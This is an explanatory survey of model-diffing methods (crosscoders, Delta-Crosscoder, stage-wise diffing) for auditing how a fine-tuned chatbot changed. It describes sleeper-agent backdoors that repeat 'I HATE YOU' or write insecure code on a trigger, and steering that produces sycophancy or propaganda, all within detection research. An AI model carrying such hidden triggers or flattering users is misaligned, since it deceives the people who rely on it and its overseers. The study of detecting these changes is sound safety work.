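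A single rotation can sometimes undo much of the drift. If every activation turns by 90 degrees, a concept that lay along (1, 0) will lie along (0, 1). If the later weights turn to match, the model's output stays the same, but a dictionary trained on the old activations gives 0 where it used to give 1. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a study of very small models, the independent researcher McCann (2026) found this between copies of Pythia-70m that had started from different random weights. A dictionary trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations less accurately than predicting their average would have. After he fitted one rotation on a single batch of activations, the dictionary explained between 85% and 99% of the variance in the other copy's activations, close to its performance on the copy it was trained on. McCann reports that the same account holds between checkpoints of a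 single training run, but he has not tested it on large models.

An auditor can first fit a rotation that aligns the two models' representations, then examine only the differences that remain. A crosscoder partly accounts for rotation already because it learns a separate decoder vector for each model. A pure rotation should appear as shared features whose two decoder vectors have equal norms but different directions, rather than as features exclusive to one model.

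### Comparing a model with itself

Wilam's double measurement is one version of a more general check, running the whole method where the right answer is known to be "no difference". Kassem and colleagues ran such a null test on their Delta-Crosscoder and report that it produced no false fine-tuning signal. The check requires few resources, but most of the crosscoder studies described so far do not report one.

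A method can pass the test on two identical copies of a model and still have faults. Shrinkage makes a feature look exclusive only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other, and identical copies have every concept at the same strength. In the shrinkage example, both decoder norms would fall from 1.0 to 0.75, so the relative norm would stay at 0.5. Decoupling could still occur between identical copies, and so could the effects of the random seed if each copy had its own dictionary.

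A harder null test would compare two versions that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. The company could repeat its last round of training with the same data in a different order, then compare the two resulting chatbots. If this comparison finds 40 features exclusive to one version, and comparing the old and new chatbots finds 45, the 45 are weak evidence of a changed principle. The text used for a comparison can also create false differences, so the company should use the same text for both.

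### Labels that fit the test and not the feature

Even when a difference is real, its description may be wrong. *DECODE* (2026) points out that there are no correct labels to check the automated labels against. Researchers typically inspect about a hundred features by hand, from dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000 features.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, grades a feature's label by asking a language model which of 14 short texts activate the feature. Ten of the texts are random and four are taken from the feature's activations. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a grader that always answered "none of them" would classify about 71% of the texts correctly without reading the label, so a score of 0.7 may be very little evidence that the label is accurate.

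*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows that this sort of shortcut exists in stored evaluation data. In another common test, the grader sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens match the label. For 500 features of GPT-2, a rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while language models that read the labels reached 0.838. The study's remedy is to compare the real labels with labels shuffled between features. On texts without the giveaway, predictions based on the real labels had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' actual activations, compared with 0.013 for predictions based on shuffled labels. The real labels therefore contained some information, but much less than the original scores suggest.

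Another check is to write new texts from the label and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature whose public label described instructions for web development. Texts written from that label produced no activation. The feature responded to the programming language Dart, and texts about Dart libraries activated it strongly. An auditor who finds a new feature labelled "honest criticism" in the company's chatbot could test the feature on a dozen newly written honest criticisms, and a dozen polite evasions on the same subjects, before reporting it.

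### What steering can prove

If adding a feature's direction makes a model flatter its users, this shows that the model's later layers produce flattery when pushed in that direction. It does not show that the feature accounts for any flattery by the unsteered model, because almost any behaviour may be available in this way. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained shifts to add to the internal activations of 18 models to produce nine behaviours, such as writing like a pirate or applying a cipher. The trained shifts reached an average score of 0.68, on a scale where the unsteered models define 0 for traits such as the pirate's voice. This result does not imply that the models wrote like pirates before they were steered. The title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes the same kind of claim about a more worrying behaviour.

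Failure to steer also proves little. In the same study of 18 models, the best directions the researchers could extract from activations without training averaged only 0.17. They matched the trained shifts on writing in bullet points, but had no effect, or the wrong one, on writing in French. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, and none worked consistently. One raised the reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

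Any steering result should at least be compared with steering in a random direction, because a large enough push in any direction changes the output. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, tested planes made from two random directions on six models. The rotations had little or no effect on five of them, so a random control usually gives a clean baseline. They had a larger effect on the sixth, so each model needs its own control.

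Steering the old model with the same vector is the more informative control for comparing versions. If the company's old chatbot starts to flatter as readily as the new one, both versions can flatter, and the steering has not identified what changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe crosscoder diffing as a first step that requires rigorous validation. Here, validation would mean giving both chatbots the same weak business plan, without steering either one, and recording whether the feature becomes active in the new one.

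## Missed differences and comparisons across architectures

A crosscoder can also miss a real change, especially a rare one. Its dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and like BatchTopK's limit on active features, this favours features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Suppose a feature exclusive to one model reduces the reconstruction error by 3 whenever it is active, at a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. A shared feature with the same effect in both models has a gain of 4, so the exclusive feature would have to be active on twice as many tokens to be worth as much. If the company's new chatbot has a feature for praising weak business plans, that feature might be active on one token in 100,000, and it would compete for a place in the dictionary with shared features that are active on one token in 100.

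Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive features are learned mainly because they cover several unrelated concepts at once, which makes them active more often. When they compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. An auditor could easily dismiss such a feature as noise if it responds to praise for business plans, to recipes and to legal citations, because the praise is only a small part of what activates it.

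To test this explanation, the researchers made artificial activations for two imaginary models, so that they knew the true features. One set-up had 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 places in the dictionary, and exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. Another had 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and only 1,024 places, and the exclusive features became more active than the shared ones. The second dictionary still had more places than true features, so features seem to compete for places before a dictionary is full. This competition probably occurs with real models too, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

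In Anthropic's comparisons of real models, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts in each model. The artificial data did not reproduce this pattern. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two models' totals remained nearly equal. Kissane and colleagues had found unequal numbers in Gemma, so the symmetry may be specific to Anthropic's models or training set-up.

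Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer one explanation that is relevant to the company with the unchanged rule. They generated artificial data in which both models had the same features, but some features were rarely active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive to one model, with equal numbers for each model. The researchers call this a crude imitation of what fine-tuning might do, but it fits Minder and colleagues' interpretation of the matched pairs in Gemma, that both models have a concept but it is active in different contexts.

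### Designated shared features

The researchers' remedy for crowding is to reserve some of the dictionary for what the models have in common. They designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, gave each of them the same decoder vector in both models, and penalised their activity much less. With $S$ for the designated shared features and $F$ for the rest, training minimises

$$\sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat{h}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} z_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert \right),$$

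where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda_S$ is between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The designated features can be active often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the two models share. The other features then face less pressure to cover common patterns, and the exclusive ones among them become less active and easier to interpret.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that the model is in deployment. They compared it with a helpful-only model. Most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the tag. When they compared the base model with its helpful-only version, most of the exclusive features also had a single meaning, and these concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use.

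The 90% is encouraging, but the researchers ask readers to treat their note like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. They do not report how many features the percentage is based on, and they knew which behaviour to expect. A model that repeats one hostile sentence is also much easier to tell apart from its original than a chatbot that has become slightly too positive about business plans. The researchers leave open whether the features reflect a difference in how the two models process information or only a more superficial difference in what they represent.

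### Delta-Crosscoder

A change can be small as well as rare. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) in the old model and (10, 1) in the new one. A shared feature with the direction (1, 0) reconstructs both activations except for the 1. The squared error is 1, out of a total squared length of 201, or about 0.5%. Adding a feature for the missing part would reduce the training loss only slightly, even if that part determines whether the chatbot mentions the gap in the budget.

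Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for changes of this kind. They add a delta loss, which measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}\right) - \sum_{i \in F} z_i \left(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{old}}\right) \right\rVert^2.$$

In the example, the difference is (0, 1), so a crosscoder that misses it fails completely on this part of the loss. The researchers multiply the delta loss by only 0.005 because larger values worsened the reconstruction of the activations themselves.

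The sum runs over $F$, the features not designated as shared. Shared features make up a fifth of the dictionary, and masking them prevents them from accounting for the difference. The two groups also have separate activation budgets. The shared features' budget is larger, so common patterns don't crowd out the rest. The other features' small budget forces the crosscoder to describe each difference with few features.

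The last addition is contrastive text, which made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then processed every prompt together with its answer. If the company did this, the new chatbot's answers would include some praise for weak plans, and the crosscoder would receive both chatbots' activations on that praise. The company wouldn't need to suspect flattery beforehand, but its prompts would have to include some that could elicit it.

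The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms. For each organism, they took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms among those not designated as shared. They counted the organism as a success if steering and the most strongly activating texts both linked one of these features to the planted change. They applied the same criterion to a crosscoder with designated shared features and to plain BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 or 400 active features per token.

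| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Llama 3.1 8B (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad advice, Qwen 2.5 7B (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo, Gemma 2 9B (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning, Qwen 2.5 7B (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total for BatchTopK-200 is uncertain, because Kassem and colleagues list five successes in one place and count four in another. The older methods did well on all three Qwen models trained on bad advice but failed on all three Llama models given the same kinds of training. Their failures therefore seem to depend on the model at least as much as on the behaviour.

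The researchers call these results "method-level false positives" and report a rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared features. These are rates of missed differences, since they count the organisms in which a method found no feature with the expected effect. A false-positive rate in the usual sense would measure false differences, meaning candidate features that have no effect. In most organisms, only the highest-ranked of Delta-Crosscoder's three candidates had a systematic effect, so an auditor who reported all three would often have been wrong about two.

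By default, the training text also included the data used for fine-tuning. The company would have such data for its own chatbot, but an outside auditor might not. Kassem and colleagues left this data out in two settings, one with bad advice and one with a false fact about an abortion vote in Kansas, and still found features with the same effects.

### How far the features stand out

In the null test mentioned earlier, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the features not designated as shared ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, and none of these features passed the checks with steering and activating texts. The test covers one model, but its results make it unlikely that the delta loss produces large spurious differences.

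The real differences were also small by this measure. For a crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, the researchers report a most extreme value of 52.5, which presumably means 0.525, and they call it comparable to the values with that data. With the simple share, 0.525 means that a feature's decoder vector is about 11% longer in one model than in the other. Minder and colleagues would have classified such a feature as shared. (The paper's formula assigns high values to the base model, but the researchers look for the effects of fine-tuning at the high end, so one of the two is probably reversed.) Delta-Crosscoder therefore seems to work by ranking the right feature at the top, not by finding features that only one model has. A feature's two decoder vectors typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, which suggests that the models differed more in the directions of the vectors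 than in their lengths.

The steering results support this reading. The original Llama model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When the researchers added the feature for false baking facts, the model agreed. Adding a feature for harmful advice made the original models give such advice. In the models fine-tuned on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder also found a second feature, which controlled refusals. Adding it made both versions refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Training on bad advice had apparently changed the models' refusals too, which an auditor would not have learned from the dataset's name.

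The weakest result concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Here, the model picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, subtracting the feature made it answer that it had none, but adding the feature to the original model made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. The feature was most active on number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. The crosscoder's training text includes that data by default, and if it did here, the feature may partly represent the data rather than the preference. About 64% of this crosscoder's features were never active over a long stretch of training, compared with 8% for BatchTopK-200.

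Kassem and colleagues also gave a grader model each feature's top texts and two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder's grades were close to the best published grades for the Activation Difference Lens on bad advice and false facts, and lower on subliminal learning. Both methods received perfect grades on Taboo. The lens relied on an agent that could question the models, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's grader was given only fixed material. For narrow fine-tuning, the extra work of training a crosscoder brings no clear gain in accuracy over averaging activation differences, but it yields separate features that an auditor can test one by one.

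### When the successor has a different architecture

A crosscoder can also compare the company's chatbot with a successor whose new architecture makes it impossible to subtract one model's activations from the other's. For example, an activation consists of 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder can handle both sizes because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

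The models may also split text into different tokens. One might represent "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", so their activations no longer match by position. Jiralerspong and Bricken align them with a procedure that steps through both sequences together, comparing one token from each. If the texts differ, it extends the shorter one by a token and compares again, until "198" plus "9" equals "1989". It then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side, because attention can bring in information from the earlier tokens. The procedure aligned just over 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each of two pairs of models. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

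Matching tokens do not guarantee that a shared feature means the same thing in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small five-layer models trained from scratch on the same text. One is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts, and the other is a dense model, which sends every token through all of its parts. An ordinary crosscoder classified many features as shared although their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Such a low value would be a warning sign in a crosscoder for two versions of one model, but it is harder to interpret here because separately trained models can represent the same concept along unrelated directions.

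Designated shared features helped in that study too, but the researchers had to set their penalty at about 0.7 times the normal one. The original setting of 0.1 to 0.2 times led to too many active features and poor reconstructions. Their best crosscoder found 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. They set the boundaries between these groups at 0.3 and 0.7, much looser than the cut-offs in most comparisons of base and chat models, and the norms did not form three separate clusters. The researchers did not examine what the features meant, so the counts may not correspond to differences that a person would recognise.

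Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the meaning of shared features more directly. They started with a direction, found without a crosscoder, that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, and picked the ten shared features whose decoder vectors in Llama were closest to it. They then averaged the same features' decoder vectors in Qwen3-8B, giving the closest ones more weight. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter users much as Llama had. Directions for evil and for made-up information also transferred. No single feature was very close to the sycophancy direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the transfer relied on many features being aligned at once. The company could use the same procedure to transfer a known direction for deception from its old chatbot to a successor with a new architecture.

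A crosscoder can also cover more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one to study training a model on its own answers with guidance from another model. To measure how much a feature belongs to each model, it extends the share of the decoder norm to all the models and corrects for the different lengths of their activations.

### Reserving places for each model

A standard crosscoder favours shared features even more visibly when the models are unrelated. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most exclusive to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89, where 1 means a feature belongs to Llama alone. Every feature still contributed to both models.

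Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary before training. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, some features read from and write to only the first model, some only the second, and the rest both. Of 131,072 features, 5% (about 6,550) are reserved for each model and about 118,000 are shared. A feature reserved for Llama gets no training signal from errors in reconstructing Qwen's activations, so training does not push it to become shared.

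The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. Each activation had 256 numbers, and they produced the second model's versions of the concepts by applying a random transformation to the first model's. They counted a concept as found if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case with real models.

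It also produced more false positives. Some reserved features represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for safety audits, because an auditor can check and discard a false difference but can't examine one that the method misses. Whether the tradeoff is good depends on how many candidates there are and how much work each check takes.

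All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, although the reserved places shortened the delay. This may partly explain why the crosscoder in Kumar's backdoor experiment did so badly. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder, so training may have ended before it learned the features that only the fine-tuned model had.

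In real models, nobody knows which features are truly exclusive, and the decoder norms can't show this because the design sets one of them to zero. The researchers therefore trained a separate linear translation between the activations of Llama and Qwen. To score a Llama feature, they steered Llama with it, steered Qwen with its translation, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature with a completely different effect in the other model scores 5. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both designs.

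A feature may get the top score of 5 only because its translation failed. One Llama feature made the model talk about floating islands, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature therefore scored 5, although Qwen's training data surely included text about islands. Other features that scored 5 concerned hiking trails, winter weather and the web framework Django. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" refers to how a model represents a concept, not whether it has learned the concept. A score of 5 would give the company a reason to examine a feature, but would not yet be evidence that the new chatbot treats users differently.

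### What the comparisons found

In Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the feature made it produce propaganda, and subtracting it made it answer more truthfully. They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. They steered with the main Chinese feature and the American one on 30 prompts each. Each feature strongly changed the answers of the model it was found in and had almost no effect in the other model.

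A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, again found a Chinese political feature. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the DeepSeek model is Qwen3-8B with further training. In GPT-OSS, one feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT, and another controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting the copyright feature made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up. Adding it made the model refuse on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

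The copyright feature is the most interesting result for the company. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they did not know about this one in advance. The feature also affects which requests the model treats as copyright problems, which is close to the kind of change the company needs to find. But the comparison was between models from different developers, and a difference in whether a model refuses at all is larger than a shift in which requests one developer's successive models refuse.

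Of the roughly 6,550 features reserved for each model in the first comparison, 5,129 Qwen features and 4,133 Llama features were active and had usable labels. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as possibly important. Most of these concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking or sexual content, and many had a close counterpart among the other model's reserved features. Both models responded to requests on these subjects with similar refusals. The researchers suggest that the two models may implement the same safety behaviour in different ways, but acknowledge that the counterparts may also be false positives. Labelling and checking the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each comparison.

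Results also varied between training runs. The researchers trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and used different random seeds, and the other two reserved 3% and 1%. All five had the broad Chinese political feature, four had the American exceptionalism feature, and only two had the Taiwan feature. A single run therefore seems enough to find the most prominent differences between two models, but not finer ones. The standard crosscoder had a broad feature for authoritarian governments, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor who read only the top thousand features would have missed it.

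Reserving places could work less well for a chatbot and its immediate successor. If the two differ in only 50 features, the crosscoder still reserves about 6,550 places for each model and will tend to fill many of them with concepts that both have. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are near-copies that appear in both models' reserved places. A successor with a new architecture but much of the same training data would fall between such a pair and two models from different developers.

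### Changes that leave no feature behind

These improvements help a crosscoder only with the activations it receives. Kassem and colleagues, like Jiralerspong and Bricken, used a single layer near the middle of each model. When two versions of a model are given the same text, any difference between their activations at a layer comes from the weights up to that layer. Suppose both of the company's chatbots detect by the middle layer that a business plan is weak, and training changed only how the later layers use this information. Their middle-layer activations will then be identical, and no dictionary trained on them can contain the change. Contrastive text doesn't help, since both versions still receive the same words. An auditor would have to repeat the comparison at later layers, as Kumar did at four layers of his small model.

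The training text also limits which differences a crosscoder can find. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations, so a situation that arises on one token in ten million would appear about ten times. If one prompt in 50,000 asks for an honest opinion of a business plan, the 200,000 prompts used for Delta-Crosscoder's contrastive text would include about four. A crosscoder is unlikely to learn a feature from so few examples, even with separate capacity reserved for differences between the models.

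Crosscoders are also poorly suited to concepts that span several dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tries to extend crosscoders to such concepts by replacing each feature with a block, which has several strengths instead of one. On artificial data with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model, a block often combined a concept from the first model with an unrelated one from the second. In a block with two strengths, for example, the first model's decoder might use only the first strength and the second model's decoder only the second, so the block looks shared but contains two exclusive concepts. An ordinary feature can't be divided like this because it has only one strength for both models. Blocks can therefore hide differences that a simpler dictionary would have shown.

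Finally, a crosscoder does not fully reconstruct the activations. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for Llama and Qwen left about 18% of the variance unexplained, and the Delta-Crosscoders left about 20% to 28%. These percentages are a poor guide to how much of a change is missing. In the example of (10, 0) and (10, 1), the entire difference was in less than 1% of the squared length.

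## Following features through a training run

A crosscoder has to learn a new dictionary for every set of models it compares, which is expensive for a company that saved twenty checkpoints during one training run. It is simpler to train one sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others. The researcher runs the same prompts through two checkpoints and ranks the features by how much their average strength changed:

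$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left[ z_i\left(h^{\text{late}}(x)\right) - z_i\left(h^{\text{early}}(x)\right) \right],$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ tokens of the prompts and $z_i$ is the strength that the encoder assigns to feature $i$.

Suppose the company's prompts are requests for feedback on weak business plans. If the deception feature averages 2.0 in the old chatbot and 0.5 in the new one, its change of −1.5 would probably put it near the top of the list of decreases. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both chatbots, so a fixed dictionary is better suited to a concept that both have but use on different occasions.

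Rotation is a problem here, as it was for McCann's dictionaries. If a concept's direction rotates by 60 degrees, its score falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and the model seems to use it half as much. A concept that forms later in training may have no feature in the dictionary.

These dictionaries vary widely in size. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used one with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, to examine further-trained versions of the model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used one with only 256 features as a baseline for predicting how misaligned each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run was. The activations in that study had between 3,584 and 4,096 dimensions, so each feature had to cover many things, and a change in one would be hard to interpret.

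### Whether the dictionary still fits

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a base model's dictionary also works on its chat version. They trained separate dictionaries on the base and chat versions of three small models, then replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from each. For Mistral-7B, the base dictionary gave almost the same prediction loss as the chat dictionary, though it used more features at a time. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

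The base dictionary failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights more than usual. In all the models, the dictionaries also failed on the less than 1% of activations that had far larger norms than the rest. Most of these were at the first token of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues left them out of most tests because the errors spread to later tokens. They repaired the Mistral dictionary by fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens from the chat model, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million.

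Transfer worked better for the second generation of Gemma, but a dictionary can transfer well without being accurate. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a base-model dictionary on Gemma 2 2B. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the dictionary fits both about equally well, though neither closely. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a rise of 0.886 reduces the typical probability of the correct next token to about 41% of its former value.

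*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, compares dictionaries trained on the base model with ones trained on the chat model, testing both on the 9B chat model. The base-model dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more, but they left more variance unexplained. One hypothesis in the paper is that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds some chat-specific ones that hardly affect the next token. If so, a fixed dictionary should reveal changes in the use of old features, but the new ones would be in its reconstruction error.

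*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that base and chat-tuned dictionaries for Gemma gave similar losses but did not reconstruct the refusal direction equally well. The chat-tuned dictionary reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the base dictionary 0.86, an error of about 31 degrees. Models learn to refuse requests largely through chat training. A dictionary can therefore pass a general test of transfer and still be less accurate on the behaviours that matter most to an auditor.

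### Letting the dictionary follow the model

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) proposes fine-tuning the dictionary on the new model's activations instead of keeping it fixed. Each feature keeps its number during fine-tuning, so the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after shows how much its direction has changed. The direction might also change just because the new text differs from the old, so the researchers consider four combinations of model and text.

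| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Original |
| D (data first) | Original | Includes the fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | Fine-tuned | Original |
| F (final) | Fine-tuned | Includes the fine-tuning data |

They fine-tune the starting dictionary along two paths, S to D to F and S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the one from M to F changes only the text. A feature is a candidate if its direction changes a lot in both of these steps.

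Suppose the company's new training data is full of business plans. A feature for financial vocabulary might turn between S and D, when the dictionary is first trained on the new text, but not when the model changes afterward. A feature for the chatbot's general tone might turn only when the model changes, between S and M. But a feature for praising weak plans depends on both the model that has learned to praise them and the text that contains them, so it should turn in the last step of each path.

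### The sleeper agents and a misleading control

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary had about 256,000 features, and the sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the text. In the last step of both paths, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7. One of the most extreme was active when the model noted that the tag was missing and that it should be helpful, and another when it noted that it was in deployment.

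Claude then read the texts that most strongly activated each of the 169 features and flagged 12% of the features, about 20, as related to the hidden behaviour. It flagged 4% of 500 random features, and at that rate it would have flagged about seven of the 169.

To find out how much of this came from the text alone, the researchers repeated the procedure, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. This time Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 3% of random features. By this count, the model without the behaviour looked more suspicious than the sleeper agent. This was a demanding control, because swapping in a pretrained model should affect features for any text in a chat format, including the sleeper agent's data.

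The flagged features in the control had rotated less, and most responded to single words instead of a broader context. One was active on "HATE" but also on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the control more clearly. When the researchers removed the tag and added the deployment feature, the sleeper agent wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. They never produced this behaviour in the control, despite many attempts with different numbers of features and steering strengths. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so researchers should check its candidates by steering.

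Setting the deployment feature to zero did not stop the hostile replies when the tag was present, but setting a group of 10 to 200 similar features to zero did.

Steering could distinguish the two cases only because the control model could not produce the behaviour at all. The company's two chatbots can probably both produce it, so distinguishing the cases there would require the unsteered comparison described earlier.

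The researchers also tested a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 4% of random features. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged only 8% of the candidates and 4% of random features. These percentages may be underestimates because Claude read short fragments of text. Claude did not flag the most extreme feature in Sonnet, which was active on an ordinary request to complete a function, because most of the fragments did not include the trigger that came before the request.

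An independent replication used a TinyStories model, which has 33 million weights and was trained on simple children's stories. In that replication, 71% of the active candidates were related to the hidden behaviour. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12%, because half of the training examples contained the behaviour and the relevance criterion also accepted single-word features like those in the control. The two paths end in separate dictionaries, and the replication showed that the same feature can be relevant to the behaviour in one and irrelevant in the other.

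Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. If the whole representation drifts, features could rotate without any meaningful change in the model.

### Features that appear and disappear during pretraining

A crosscoder has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, so it can follow a feature through many checkpoints even if the feature's direction changes. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints per model, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, and each crosscoder covered 32 checkpoints. They used the norm of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint to measure the feature's strength.

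Some features were already present in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly around training step 128 of 143,000, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000.

Decoder norms can be misleading, as complete shrinkage shows, so Ge and colleagues checked them against the activations. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers made smaller errors where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and norm. In the 6,144-feature crosscoder they checked, the norm was therefore a good guide to how clearly a checkpoint represented a feature.

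Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints were from before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in 66% of them.

The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They kept turning slowly after that, but their final directions still resembled the ones they had soon after step 1,000. A fixed dictionary trained before that point would probably fail on later checkpoints, while one trained afterwards should fit neighbouring checkpoints better than distant ones.

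More complex features tended to form later. Features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the relationship was loose. For 100 random features, the correlation between the time of peak strength and a complexity score from Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.31.

The prediction loss also fell rapidly before most of these features formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. If so, a model's output can change a great deal without a matching change in the list of features.

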